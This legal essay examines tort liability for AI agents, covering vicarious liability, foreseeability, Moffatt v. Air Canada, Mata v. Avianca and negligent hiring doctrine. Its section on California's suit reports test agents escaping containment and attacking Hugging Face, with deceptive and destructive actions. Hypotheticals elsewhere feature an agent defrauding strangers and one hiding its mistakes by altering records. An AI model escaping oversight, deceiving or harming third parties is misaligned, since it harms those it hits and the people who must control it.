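In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that this is the wrong thing to judge. He writes mainly about developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems underlying most current AI agents, but much of his argument also applies to deployers.

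In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user eats it and becomes seriously ill. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent, by analogy with a professional who invents information for a client. If the model instead took the answer from a database its developer had attached, a court would have to ask whether the model should have distrusted the database, or even the developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability might depend on this. In his view, a developer that was careless in supplying the database should presumptively be liable, however reasonably the model behaved.

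The same problem could easily arise if the pharmacy gave its AI agent an out-of-date dosing table and the agent followed it exactly. The agent would have acted as a careful clerk would, so there would be no "artificial negligence" to attribute to the pharmacy, even though the pharmacy was careless in supplying the table.

In a similar example from Ramakrishnan, a user's messages to one chatbot suggest that she is suicidal. A week later, a different chatbot from the same company gives her dangerous information that the first should have withheld if she had asked it. The second chatbot did not have the earlier messages, so it may not count as negligent, and the company would be less exposed to liability than if she had used the same chatbot twice. Liability ought to depend on whether the company should have shared the warning between the two chatbots.

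These examples show that vicarious liability cannot replace direct liability, but they are weaker evidence that the law should not have both. Human staff create the same gaps. One clerk learns of a patient's allergy, another fills the next order, and each does the job carefully with the information available. The patient then sues the pharmacy for poor record-keeping, and nobody thinks this makes vicarious liability for clerks a mistake.

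Ramakrishnan's argument about incentives is a stronger objection to having both. Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using its model for cyberattacks. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can verify users' identities before giving them access to a model that complies readily. If the developer must pay for the model's "negligence", it has some reason to choose refusal training even when identity checks would prevent as much harm or more, because a cautious model may have behaved reasonably even if a criminal deceived it, whereas a compliant model looks careless if a criminal gets past the identity check.

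The pharmacy might choose between training the AI agent to query unusual doses and installing a separate program that blocks them. Suppose four patients a year would be injured either way. With the trained agent, the four errors might be ones that a careful clerk would also have missed, and the pharmacy would pay nothing. With the separate program, they might be obvious blunders by the agent that the program failed to catch, and the pharmacy would pay for all four. The law would therefore favour training the agent, even though the two arrangements are equally safe.

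A similar bias already exists with human staff, since an employer pays only for careless errors and can make errors look less careless by improving training. That bias is probably weaker, because no employer can adjust its clerks' caution as directly as a developer can adjust a model's. One answer is to compare the whole dispensing process, including the separate program, with what a careful human operation would have achieved. Ramakrishnan considers a version of this for a company's suite of chatbots and finds it strained, partly because a company could change its liability by grouping the chatbots differently. The idea seems more natural for a pharmacy, where a single process produces the parcel the patient receives.

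It is still unclear what counts as carelessness when a model produces an answer with no intelligible reasoning behind it. Comparing error rates is one possible test, but it has its own difficulties.

### Fraud, false imprisonment and the limits of negligence

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage over negligence law, which does not cover some kinds of harm, including some that human employees commit deliberately.

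Ramakrishnan imagines that a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds an innocent person to do so. The victim's loss is purely economic, so negligence law usually gives her no remedy unless the parties have a special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, but could not recover it from the accountants. Ramakrishnan points out that the established rule treats a developer that carelessly released the fraudulent agent like those accountants, even though most people would see an enormous difference.

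False imprisonment, confining someone without legal justification, raises the same problem. Ramakrishnan describes a shop that uses an AI agent to detain suspected thieves, for instance by locking the doors. The agent malfunctions and detains a shopper whom nobody had reason to suspect. In most common-law countries, false imprisonment must be intentional, and there is no duty to take care to avoid it. If a human guard had detained her in the course of the job, she could have sued the shop for the guard's wrong. She might argue that the shop itself intended to confine people when it installed the system, but a court could answer that it never intended to confine anyone innocent.

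Vicarious liability would close these gaps if the law treated the AI agent's behaviour as fraud or false imprisonment. The agent's supposed lack of intentions need not prevent this. Ramakrishnan thinks that an AI agent capable of pursuing ends has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Ayres and Balkin disagree that AI programs actually have intentions, but would have courts presume that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, which would often lead to the same result.

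Ramakrishnan would instead change negligence law so that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI systems do not do things that would be serious wrongs if a human did them. This duty has the advantage of reaching businesses that are not in an employer's position, such as a testing firm that grossly failed to check the model. But it still requires somebody to have been careless. If the shop tested its system thoroughly, the shopper cannot recover from it under this duty, whereas a shopper whom a human guard wrongly detains can recover from an equally careful shop. His proposal therefore narrows the difference between a deployer's liability for an AI agent and an employer's for a human employee, but does not remove it.

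### An agent that owes no duties

Another objection is that an AI agent does not meet the legal definition of an agent. In law, an agent agrees to act for the principal and owes it fiduciary duties, which means putting the principal's interests first. An AI agent acts for the pharmacy but owes it no loyalty, and the pharmacy cannot sue it for disloyalty.

Lior answers that fiduciary duties exist to control conflicts of interest, and that an AI agent has no interests. She worries about "excessive loyalty", where the system takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. Her answer assumes that AI systems are narrow tools with a single purpose. It fits general-purpose models less well, because their behaviour can depart from what their users want in ways that nobody specified.

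The patient is outside the relationship between the pharmacy and its delegate. When she sues over a clerk's mistake, she doesn't have to prove that the clerk was disloyal to the pharmacy, and the clerk's duties to the pharmacy don't compensate her for her injury. A legislature could therefore make deployers liable to outsiders for an AI agent's mistakes without pretending that software owes anyone loyalty.

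An AI agent's lack of legal duties matters more in the relationship between principal and delegate. A clerk must follow lawful instructions, so the pharmacy has a legal right to direct her work, whereas its power over an AI agent is purely technical. The pharmacy can switch the agent off instantly, but it may be less sure than with a clerk that its instructions will be applied as intended. If the pharmacy pays for harm the agent causes, it can't recover the money from the agent, though it may be able to recover it from the developer.

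### What a frolic of its own could mean

An employee who leaves the scope of employment for private business is, in the traditional phrase, on "a frolic of his own". Lior argues that this exception to the employer's liability does not apply to AI. A human servant's life has an "agent share" and an "autonomous share", and the employer answers only for the first. An AI agent has no autonomous share while it is switched on, so Lior concludes that nothing it does can fall outside its principal's liability.

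Ramakrishnan reaches the opposite result in one of his cases. A user tells an AI agent to buy party supplies. While browsing the web, the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine severely to bring this fraud within the scope of the agent's employment.

The American test in section 7.07 does not settle the disagreement. The fraud served no purpose of the user's, which counts towards excluding it from the scope of employment. But the rule assumes an employee who has other purposes, such as the grudge that led a Morrisons auditor to leak his colleagues' data, and an AI agent that departs from its task has no personal purposes to pursue.

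The reason for excepting an employee's frolics also seems not to apply to an AI agent. Employees are personally liable for what they do outside work, so a cyclist injured by a clerk on a private shopping trip can at least sue the clerk. If an AI agent leaves its task and defrauds a stranger, the stranger cannot sue the agent. An exception for frolics would therefore protect the deployer and leave the stranger with no one to sue, unless some other rule provides a claim against the developer.

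Lior's version may still be too broad. If someone broke into the pharmacy's system and used the AI agent to attack a hospital, she would treat the hacker as the temporary principal. Since hackers are hard to find, she would then turn to the designer or manufacturer before the owner, because the owner can do little to prevent the attack. So even on her account, a deployer is not liable for everything its AI agent does.

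A more workable limit is the Canadian approach in *Bazley*, under which liability depends on whether the employer's business materially increased the risk of the wrong. Suppose the pharmacy gives its AI agent an email account and a payment card to reorder stock, and the agent uses them to defraud a stranger. The fraud is unrelated to dispensing tablets, but the pharmacy supplied the means. If a thief copies the software and runs it on his own computer, the pharmacy's deployment has little to do with any harm the copy causes. Under this test a deployer would sometimes be liable where an employer would not, because a private motive, which can relieve an employer of liability for an employee's wrong, would no longer be decisive.

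### What tribunals and lawmakers have done

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could travel first and apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

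In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

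Rivers did not apply vicarious liability, though people often cite the case as proof that companies answer for their AI systems. He decided that Air Canada had itself failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He had little evidence for this, since the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he relied largely on its failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another. A wrong answer was thus nearly enough to establish carelessness, which brought the result close to strict liability. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wrote to fellow private-law scholars that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, because it was a small claim in which Moffatt had no lawyer and Air Canada barely explained its position.

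English courts may require more than a false statement to find a business negligent. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Taskforce agrees that a business could be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it holds the chatbot out as speaking on its behalf. But when judging negligence, the Taskforce would focus on careless decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than the false statement itself. On that approach, a firm with good testing records could defeat a negligence claim like Moffatt's.

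The American cases that Ramakrishnan lists do little to clarify whether a business that uses somebody else's AI agent is in the position of an employer. They include claims over chatbots against the chatbots' developers, Character Technologies and OpenAI.

California's legislature acted against the defence that "the AI did it" although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with it and gave *Moffatt* as an attempt. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that someone else was to blame. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) records that the governor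 approved it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition in California's new section as narrow, and the text supports that description. The section does not make AI agents employees or make deployers liable without fault, and it lets defendants present evidence that others were partly to blame.

The rule against blaming an AI agent's autonomy mainly affects defendants that were careless. If a pharmacy never tested its AI agent on children's prescriptions and the agent gives a child an adult dose, the pharmacy can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the dose on its own. It can still argue that the developer hid a known fault, or that no reasonable pharmacy would have anticipated this kind of error. Courts may struggle to separate that last argument from the prohibited one, because an AI agent's autonomy often makes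 its errors hard to foresee.

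## Foreseeing an error nobody could have predicted in detail

Suppose a manufacturer launches a 50-milligram tablet whose name ends in "10" because each pack holds ten tablets. A pharmacy's AI agent reads the 10 as the strength and sends a pack to a patient whose doctor prescribed 10 milligrams, so she takes five times her dose. Nobody at the pharmacy or at the company that built the agent had imagined this particular mistake.

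The pharmacy will say that it could not have foreseen the injury. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. In American law, a lack of foreseeability can defeat a negligence claim at three points.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and in most states the answer depends partly on foreseeability. The best-known case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care generally, and that a jury should consider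 foreseeability later, when deciding how far liability extends.

American states still disagree about the role of foreseeability in deciding whether a duty exists. Cecil Abungu reports in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when deciding that question, partly because judges often misused it. Courts in New York still look closely at the facts of each case before recognising a duty.

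The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached its duty. It considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from another scholar, Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. The jury must also judge the defendant by what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time.

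Proximate cause requires that the injury not be too remote a result of the carelessness. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happened usually need not be. Abungu warns that a claim can fail if events unfolded in an unexpected way, but in some of the cases he cites, courts held that the harm was foreseeable despite a strange chain of events. In one, a collision derailed a railway engine and sent it round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed.

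### How broadly to describe the harm

These rules leave open what counts as a kind of harm. The patient's lawyer will say her injury resulted from "a wrong dose", which any pharmacy can foresee, while the pharmacy's lawyer will say it resulted from "a wrong dose caused by an odd product name", which nobody foresaw. Both descriptions are true, and the law doesn't specify how detailed the description should be, so different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

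One sensible way to choose is to look at the precaution the patient says the pharmacy should have taken. Suppose she argues that it should have installed a simple program to compare the strength of the tablets in each parcel with the strength prescribed. The program would have caught this error whether the cause was an odd name, a smudged scan or a number the agent made up. To see why the program was worth installing, the pharmacy only had to foresee that its agent would sometimes pick the wrong strength.

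Suppose she argues instead that the pharmacy should have screened new products for names containing misleading numbers. Only somebody who had already thought of the naming problem would think of that precaution, so the narrower description is the right one and she will probably lose. The injury and the mistake are the same in both versions, but what the pharmacy had to foresee is different.

This approach also explains why some injuries are too remote. Suppose the patient notices the mistake before taking a tablet, drives back to complain and is hit by another car. She would not have been on the road without the pharmacy's mistake. But failing to check a dose is careless because of the risk of poisoning, and her injury did not come from that risk.

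### A surprising clerk and a surprising machine

A human employee can surprise an employer completely. Suppose a pharmacy clerk with fifteen years of good conduct loses her temper and throws a bottle at a courier. If the courier claims that the pharmacy hired or supervised her carelessly, its managers can reply that nothing in her record suggested violence, but that reply usually won't defeat a claim that the pharmacy is vicariously liable for what she did.

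For ordinary mistakes, the employer's foresight matters even less. If a clerk sends out the tablets with the misleading name, a court asks what a careful clerk holding the pack would have noticed. The strength printed on the box is 50 milligrams, so she should have noticed that she had the wrong tablets. The pharmacy is liable for her carelessness even if no manager had heard of the product.

If the AI agent makes the same mistake and there is no vicarious liability, the patient has to show what the managers should have anticipated. The managers never saw the parcel, and they may have chosen and configured the system months before the product existed. Automation therefore changes whose foresight the court examines and the point in time at which it examines it. A narrow description of the harm helps the pharmacy much more at the AI site than at the clerks' site, while a broad one restores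 part of the protection the patient lost when the pharmacy replaced its clerks.

The patient is in a better position, though, because facts about people in general are weak evidence about one person. Every large employer knows that some employees lose their tempers, but it can rarely tell from this which ones. In the cases about drivers who fell ill at the wheel, courts likewise asked what the driver could have known about his own health, not how many drivers collapse each year.

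An AI agent's individual errors can be as unpredictable as a human employee's, but if two pharmacies use the same version of an agent and it misreads labels at one, that is evidence about how it may behave at the other. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what such systems will do, but adds that the systems' decisions, like those of humans, are inherently imperfect, so wider use will inevitably harm some people. A manager who claims that they could not have foreseen a particular mistake is often right, but it is much harder to believe that they could not have foreseen mistakes of that type, especially if somebody has measured the agent's error rate.

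### Unpredictability as a design choice

Many legal scholars have worried that the foreseeability requirement will protect the people behind AI systems from liability. Yavar Bathaee, for instance, points out that AI models can find solutions that no human would think of. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it seems odd to expect a "reasonable person" to foresee it.

Abungu argues that unpredictability is not simply a fact about the technology. His argument starts from abstraction, the ordinary engineering practice of specifying some parts of a problem and leaving others out. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from, and so decides what the design is responsible for.

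He then argues that AI developers make the same sort of decision about how their systems reach an answer. They could use simpler methods that people can follow, such as written rules or decision trees, but they usually prefer transformers, the complex neural networks behind today's language models, because these are more accurate and can do more. Developers choose autonomy in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies what earns a reward and lets the system find its own strategies, and so gives up the ability to say what it will do in every situation.

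Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers use opacity and unpredictability as a defence if these come from choices the developers made for performance and commercial success. He compares this with cases in which American courts shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct had made the facts hard to prove. He limits his proposal to personal injury, where tort law is most protective.

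He concludes that judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty should treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of its AI agent. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The injured person would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change, so a developer could still show that it took reasonable care or that the specific injury was too remote.

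Abungu illustrates the change with a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty case by case, the developer can argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who agrees may end the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would ask only whether the death falls into the broad category, and the case would move on to whether the developer had been careful. In Oregon, where courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage, nothing would change. In Iowa and Nebraska, where policy reasons can displace a presumed duty, he would accept only extraordinary ones, such as national security.

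The weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers had a real alternative. No decision tree can read a doctor's rambling letter and act on it, and for much of what AI agents do, the only alternative to an opaque system is to have no system. Abungu anticipates the objection that such systems are intrinsically unpredictable and replies that better design choices could make them significantly less so, but he gives little evidence of how much.

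A weaker version of his argument avoids this problem. A developer that sells an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail has still chosen to expose people to that unpredictability. It should not be able to treat the resulting errors as unforeseeable, even if a more transparent agent was impossible.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that nobody can take precautions against harm they cannot foresee, so liability for it will make no one safer. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the change might encourage generally safer designs. The second answer has merit because some precautions work against errors that nobody has imagined. For example, a program that blocks every dose above a fixed maximum will stop an overdose whatever went wrong inside the agent.

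### A deployer that designed nothing

Abungu limits his proposal to developers. His fairness argument, as he states it, does not apply to the pharmacy, because the pharmacy did not choose a transformer or train anything.

The weaker version does apply, at least in part. The pharmacy chose to give its dispensing to a system whose errors nobody can predict in detail. It could have kept its clerks, or bought ordinary software that matches product codes against prescriptions. Because a transparent alternative existed, the pharmacy's choice is easier to criticise than that of many developers. The argument is less convincing for a small clinic whose records supplier adds an AI agent in a routine update, or for a deployer that asked about known faults which the developer concealed.

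Even if courts extended the proposal to deployers, the pharmacy's own patient would gain little, because the pharmacy plainly owes her a duty of care already. She is more likely to lose on breach or proximate cause, and Abungu would not change the law on either.

A rule that treats all personal injuries from a malfunctioning agent as foreseeable might do more for people who never dealt with the pharmacy. Suppose the agent sends a driver a sedative that is far too strong, and he falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist. In a state that examines duty case by case, the pharmacy could argue that it owed the cyclist no duty, much as the railway did in *Palsgraf*. The rule would defeat that argument by making the cyclist's injury foreseeable.

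### Whether broad categories make everything foreseeable

Two other scholars would describe the risk broadly in more cases. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold AI developers liable if they should have anticipated the general type of risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. The proposal concerns proximate cause. If courts also applied it to deployers, it would help the pharmacy's patient more than a change to duty would.

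Herbosch is the most relevant of the three to deployers. As Abungu summarises his view, negligence liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch criticises "technological exceptionalism", his term for the belief that AI is so unusual that existing law can't deal with it. He argues that AI agents are mostly like other products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. He seems right about foreseeability. A court that holds a pharmacy liable for a wrong dose with a novel cause does much the same as the court that held that a taxi's crash proximately caused a death from a falling stone.

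The obvious objection to all three is that a broad enough category covers every injury. It is hard to think of any injury by an AI agent that does not involve misuse, malfunction or misalignment. If every such injury is foreseeable, foreseeability no longer helps to decide when a defendant should pay.

The objection isn't serious at the duty stage. Arizona's courts decide duty without considering foreseeability, and an injured person there still has to prove carelessness. The objection is stronger at the proximate cause stage. If the relevant category were "any injury from a malfunctioning agent", the pharmacy might have to pay a patient who was hit by a car on her way to return the tablets. The category has to be narrower, and the precaution the pharmacy omitted is a good guide to how narrow. "A wrong dose" excludes the car crash but still includes the error involving the odd product name.

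Foreseeable harm alone also does not establish negligence, contrary to the objection. Everyone can foresee that cars will kill people, but careful drivers are not negligent just because they drive. Likewise, if the pharmacy foresaw wrong doses and took every reasonable precaution, it is not negligent when one gets through. Describing the foreseeable harm broadly stops the pharmacy from winning merely because the error was new, but the patient still has to show what the pharmacy should have done differently.

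Foreseeability is harder to judge when a failure seems to belong to no known type. Weil distinguishes fairly predictable AI failures from others, such as complex misalignment, whose foreseeability is much more uncertain. Suppose the pharmacy's agent starts altering its own records to hide its mistakes. Whether a reasonable pharmacy should have anticipated that depends on what people in its position knew about AI agents at the time.

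### The lawyer who trusted ChatGPT

Public knowledge can change quickly, as it did after *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and the airline argued that he had missed a two-year deadline. His lawyers responded with a brief that cited and quoted six court decisions, all of which ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used it said he could not imagine that it would make up cases.

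*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly offered this kind of excuse. Some said they had thought of the tool as something like Westlaw, a commercial database of real decisions. The excuse was not absurd in early 2023, because ChatGPT had been available to the public for only a few months.

Judge P. Kevin Castel nevertheless imposed sanctions for bad faith. Restrepo and colleagues explain that he did so because the lawyers had avoided information that should have alarmed them and had continued to vouch for the cases after the court questioned whether they existed, not because they had used ChatGPT in the first place. *Mata* therefore shows that surprise is no excuse after a clear warning, but it does not establish that a reasonable lawyer would have foreseen the original error.

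The whole profession has had that warning since 2024. The American Bar Association and authorities in several states, including Texas and California, have told lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients. Restrepo and colleagues say this guidance has substantially weakened the excuse. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case, a federal judge found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. Restrepo and colleagues cite this case and a 2026 appeals court decision, *Fletcher v. Experian*, as evidence that courts can punish such filings under existing duties. But courts do not punish them automatically. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith.

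These decisions concern professional discipline, and judges applying such rules do not have to find negligence. But the lawyers, like the pharmacy, had merely chosen to use a system that somebody else designed. Courts held them responsible without any theory about abstraction, because lawyers answer for whatever they sign. A client who loses a case because of invented citations might sue for malpractice, which is a form of negligence. Restrepo and colleagues think a reasonably prudent lawyer must now know about this risk and check for it.

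Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is predictable in a stronger, mathematical sense. They model one "attention head", a component of a language model that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. They reduce a legal brief to four types of content (case facts, sound law, an unsettled legal question and invented law) and represent each with a short list of numbers. At each step, the model produces the type that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given some facts and an unsettled question, it repeats the facts twice, produces sound law six times and then switches to invented law, at a step they can calculate.

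They chose those numbers, and they acknowledge that a real language model has many layers and heads. Their calculation is therefore better evidence that such a switch can happen than that it explains what ChatGPT did in *Mata*. Negligence does not depend on the calculation. A reasonable lawyer has to know that the tool sometimes invents cases, and by 2024 any lawyer could have learned that from a newspaper.

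Knowledge would change the pharmacy's position in the same way. Before anyone noticed the misleading product name, the pharmacy could foresee wrong doses in general but not this cause. If the developer then warns every customer about names that contain numbers, the pharmacy can foresee that cause too. A patient injured a month later can reasonably argue that the pharmacy should have screened its product list, an argument that would probably have failed for the first patient.

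### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, and the case is now before a California court.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during such experiments, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also alleges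 OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Because the state describes the harm broadly, it does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular, or knew how the agents would carry it out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's statement that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, so nobody could have predicted the exact route. The state also treats the models' unpredictability as evidence against the company, alleging that OpenAI was well aware that they "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. On this view, a company that knows its system is unpredictable has reason to expect harm from that alone.

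OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. His first point could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability. If every laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly say that nobody expected it, though Pusateri did not say when they identified it. The same point may slightly help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, though common practice is not a complete defence.

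No court has ruled on these allegations, and the suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns conduct that endangers the community, rather than on negligence. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and orders that would change OpenAI's practices. OpenAI had also built the agents it was running and, according to the state, knew they were dangerous, whereas a pharmacy that buys a finished product knows far less about it.

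But the attack was public, and other firms can learn from it as lawyers learned from *Mata*. A company that now gives an AI agent broad, unmonitored access to the internet will find it harder to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen the agent breaking into someone else's computers.

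## Careful selection, supervision and removal of a delegate

A pharmacy that can foresee wrong doses must take reasonable steps to prevent them, which often include choosing a better delegate, supervising it more closely or no longer using it. American courts have worked out how carefully an employer must select, supervise and remove human employees. These rules matter more for an AI agent than for a clerk, because a patient injured by a careless clerk can usually hold the pharmacy vicariously liable instead.

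### The test for negligent hiring

Under New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Negligent Hiring* (2007), jurors can find an employer negligent in hiring someone only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the employee was unfit, incompetent or dangerous in some particular way. The employer must also have been able to foresee that a person with that trait would put others at risk. The injured person must then prove that the negligent hiring was a proximate cause of the injury, which here means a substantial factor in bringing it about.

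An employer has "reason to know" whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed. The instruction gives the example of a taxi firm that looks at an applicant's licence but never checks whether the state has revoked it. No fixed procedure is enough in every case. Jurors consider the interview process, the nature of the job, whether the employer checked references, and what it could have learned without extraordinary effort or cost. In deciding whether the danger was foreseeable, they also consider how closely the employer would supervise the employee, whether the job gave access to people's homes, and how vulnerable those people were.

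The instruction tells jurors to use "foresight, not hindsight". An employee who has hurt someone looks unfit for the job, so jurors must ask what the employer had reason to know when it hired him or kept him on.

New Jersey's highest court recognised this kind of claim in *DiCosala v. Kay* (1982). At a Boy Scout camp in 1973, a 19-year-old counsellor picked up a handgun, playfully pointed it at a six-year-old boy and pulled the trigger, apparently thinking it was empty. The shot hit the boy in the neck and crippled him. This happened during a purely social visit to the quarters of the boy's uncle, a ranger who lived at the camp, so the scouting organisations were not vicariously liable for the counsellor or the ranger. But they knew that the ranger kept guns at home and had guests there. Justice Handler held that they owed the boy a duty to take care in continuing to employ the ranger, and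 sent the case to trial.

A later New Jersey case reached the opposite result. An employee took nitric acid from work, broke into his estranged wife's home and threw the acid in her face and their four-year-old daughter's. In *Johnson v. Usdin Louis Co., Inc*, Coleman (1991) found that the employer owed the victims no duty, because there was no evidence that it knew of anything dangerous about him. The employer had admitted that it had no procedure to stop staff taking acid home. Coleman feared that finding it liable on these facts would expose virtually every employer to liability, since even secretaries work with things they could use as weapons.

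The known flaw must also match the harm. Capehart Scatchard, a New Jersey law firm, describes a delivery company that promoted a driver to dispatcher after his licence was suspended. He took a van without permission, fell asleep at the wheel and hit someone. The appeals court rejected the claim against the company, partly because a suspended licence did not suggest that he would steal a van.

It may be harder to tell which harms a known flaw makes likely in an AI agent than in a human employee. A pharmacy whose AI agent writes rude emails has no particular reason to expect wrong doses. But if the agent invents delivery addresses when a form is incomplete, it could also invent a missing dose, and a careful manager would test for that.

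### Hiring someone and keeping him on

An employer knows more about an employee after four years than on his first day, so courts may judge the decision to keep him differently from the decision to hire him. *Yunker v. Honeywell, Inc* (Lansing, 1993), a Minnesota case, did so. Randy Landin had worked for Honeywell before he went to prison for strangling a co-worker, and Honeywell rehired him as a custodian in 1984. He then harassed women at work, challenged one man to fight and threatened to kill another colleague, and Honeywell twice moved him to a different site. In 1988 he became hostile to Kathleen Nesser, a colleague who had stopped seeing him socially after he showed a romantic interest in her. On 1 July she found a death threat scratched on her locker. Honeywell accepted his resignation on 11 July, and on 19 July he shot her dead in her driveway.

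The Minnesota Court of Appeals held that Honeywell owed Nesser no duty when it hired Landin, despite the earlier killing, because his job involved no contact with the public and little with colleagues. The court also feared that treating every former prisoner as dangerous would deter employers from hiring them and so make rehabilitation harder. A claim for careless supervision failed because Landin was not on Honeywell's premises or using its property when he killed Nesser.

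The claim that Honeywell was negligent in keeping him on survived. By the summer of 1988, his conduct at work had made violence against colleagues, and Nesser in particular, foreseeable. The court decided only that Honeywell owed her a duty at that point. It left open whether Honeywell had breached the duty by failing to discipline or dismiss him, and whether that failure had caused her death.

Lansing contrasted Landin with the resident manager in an earlier case, *Ponticas*, whose employer gave him a passkey to tenants' homes without properly investigating his background. The manager sexually assaulted a tenant. How much an employer must find out about an employee therefore depends on what the job would allow a bad employee to do.

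Both points apply to the pharmacy. It might have had good reason to buy its AI agent in January but not to keep using it in June. An agent that can release parcels without anyone checking them holds something like a passkey, so the pharmacy should investigate it more thoroughly than one that only drafts labels for a pharmacist.

### Whether the claim fits software

A claim of negligent hiring requires that the employee committed a wrong, a requirement McDonald (2026) restates for Iowa in *Baldwin v. Central Iowa Hospital Corp*. An AI agent cannot commit such a wrong, so taken literally, the claim might not apply to it.

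This problem is probably about what to call the agent. In *DiCosala*, Handler based the employer's duty on a wider rule that anyone who deals with the public must use reasonable care in employing "people as well as machinery". That rule supports treating the agent as equipment, and a court can then ask the same questions about what the pharmacy knew and should have found out.

*Baldwin* also shows how much automation changes the evidence a jury hears. A nurse fastened a patient's dialysis tubing to his bed rail with no slack. When she repositioned him, the catheter came out of his neck and his heart stopped. He died twelve days later, though the hospital disputes the cause. His widow wanted to argue that the hospital should not have kept the nurse after she was involved in another patient's death about two years earlier. The hospital had conceded vicarious liability for any negligence by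 the nurse, so the Iowa Supreme Court barred that claim, as California's did in *Diaz v. Carcamo*. HCAMag's *Iowa Supreme Court bars negligent retention claims when vicarious liability is conceded* (2026) points out that employers can now keep awkward personnel files out of a trial by conceding vicarious liability. Indiana and Missouri have similar rules, while Georgia, Illinois and Tennessee allow both claims.

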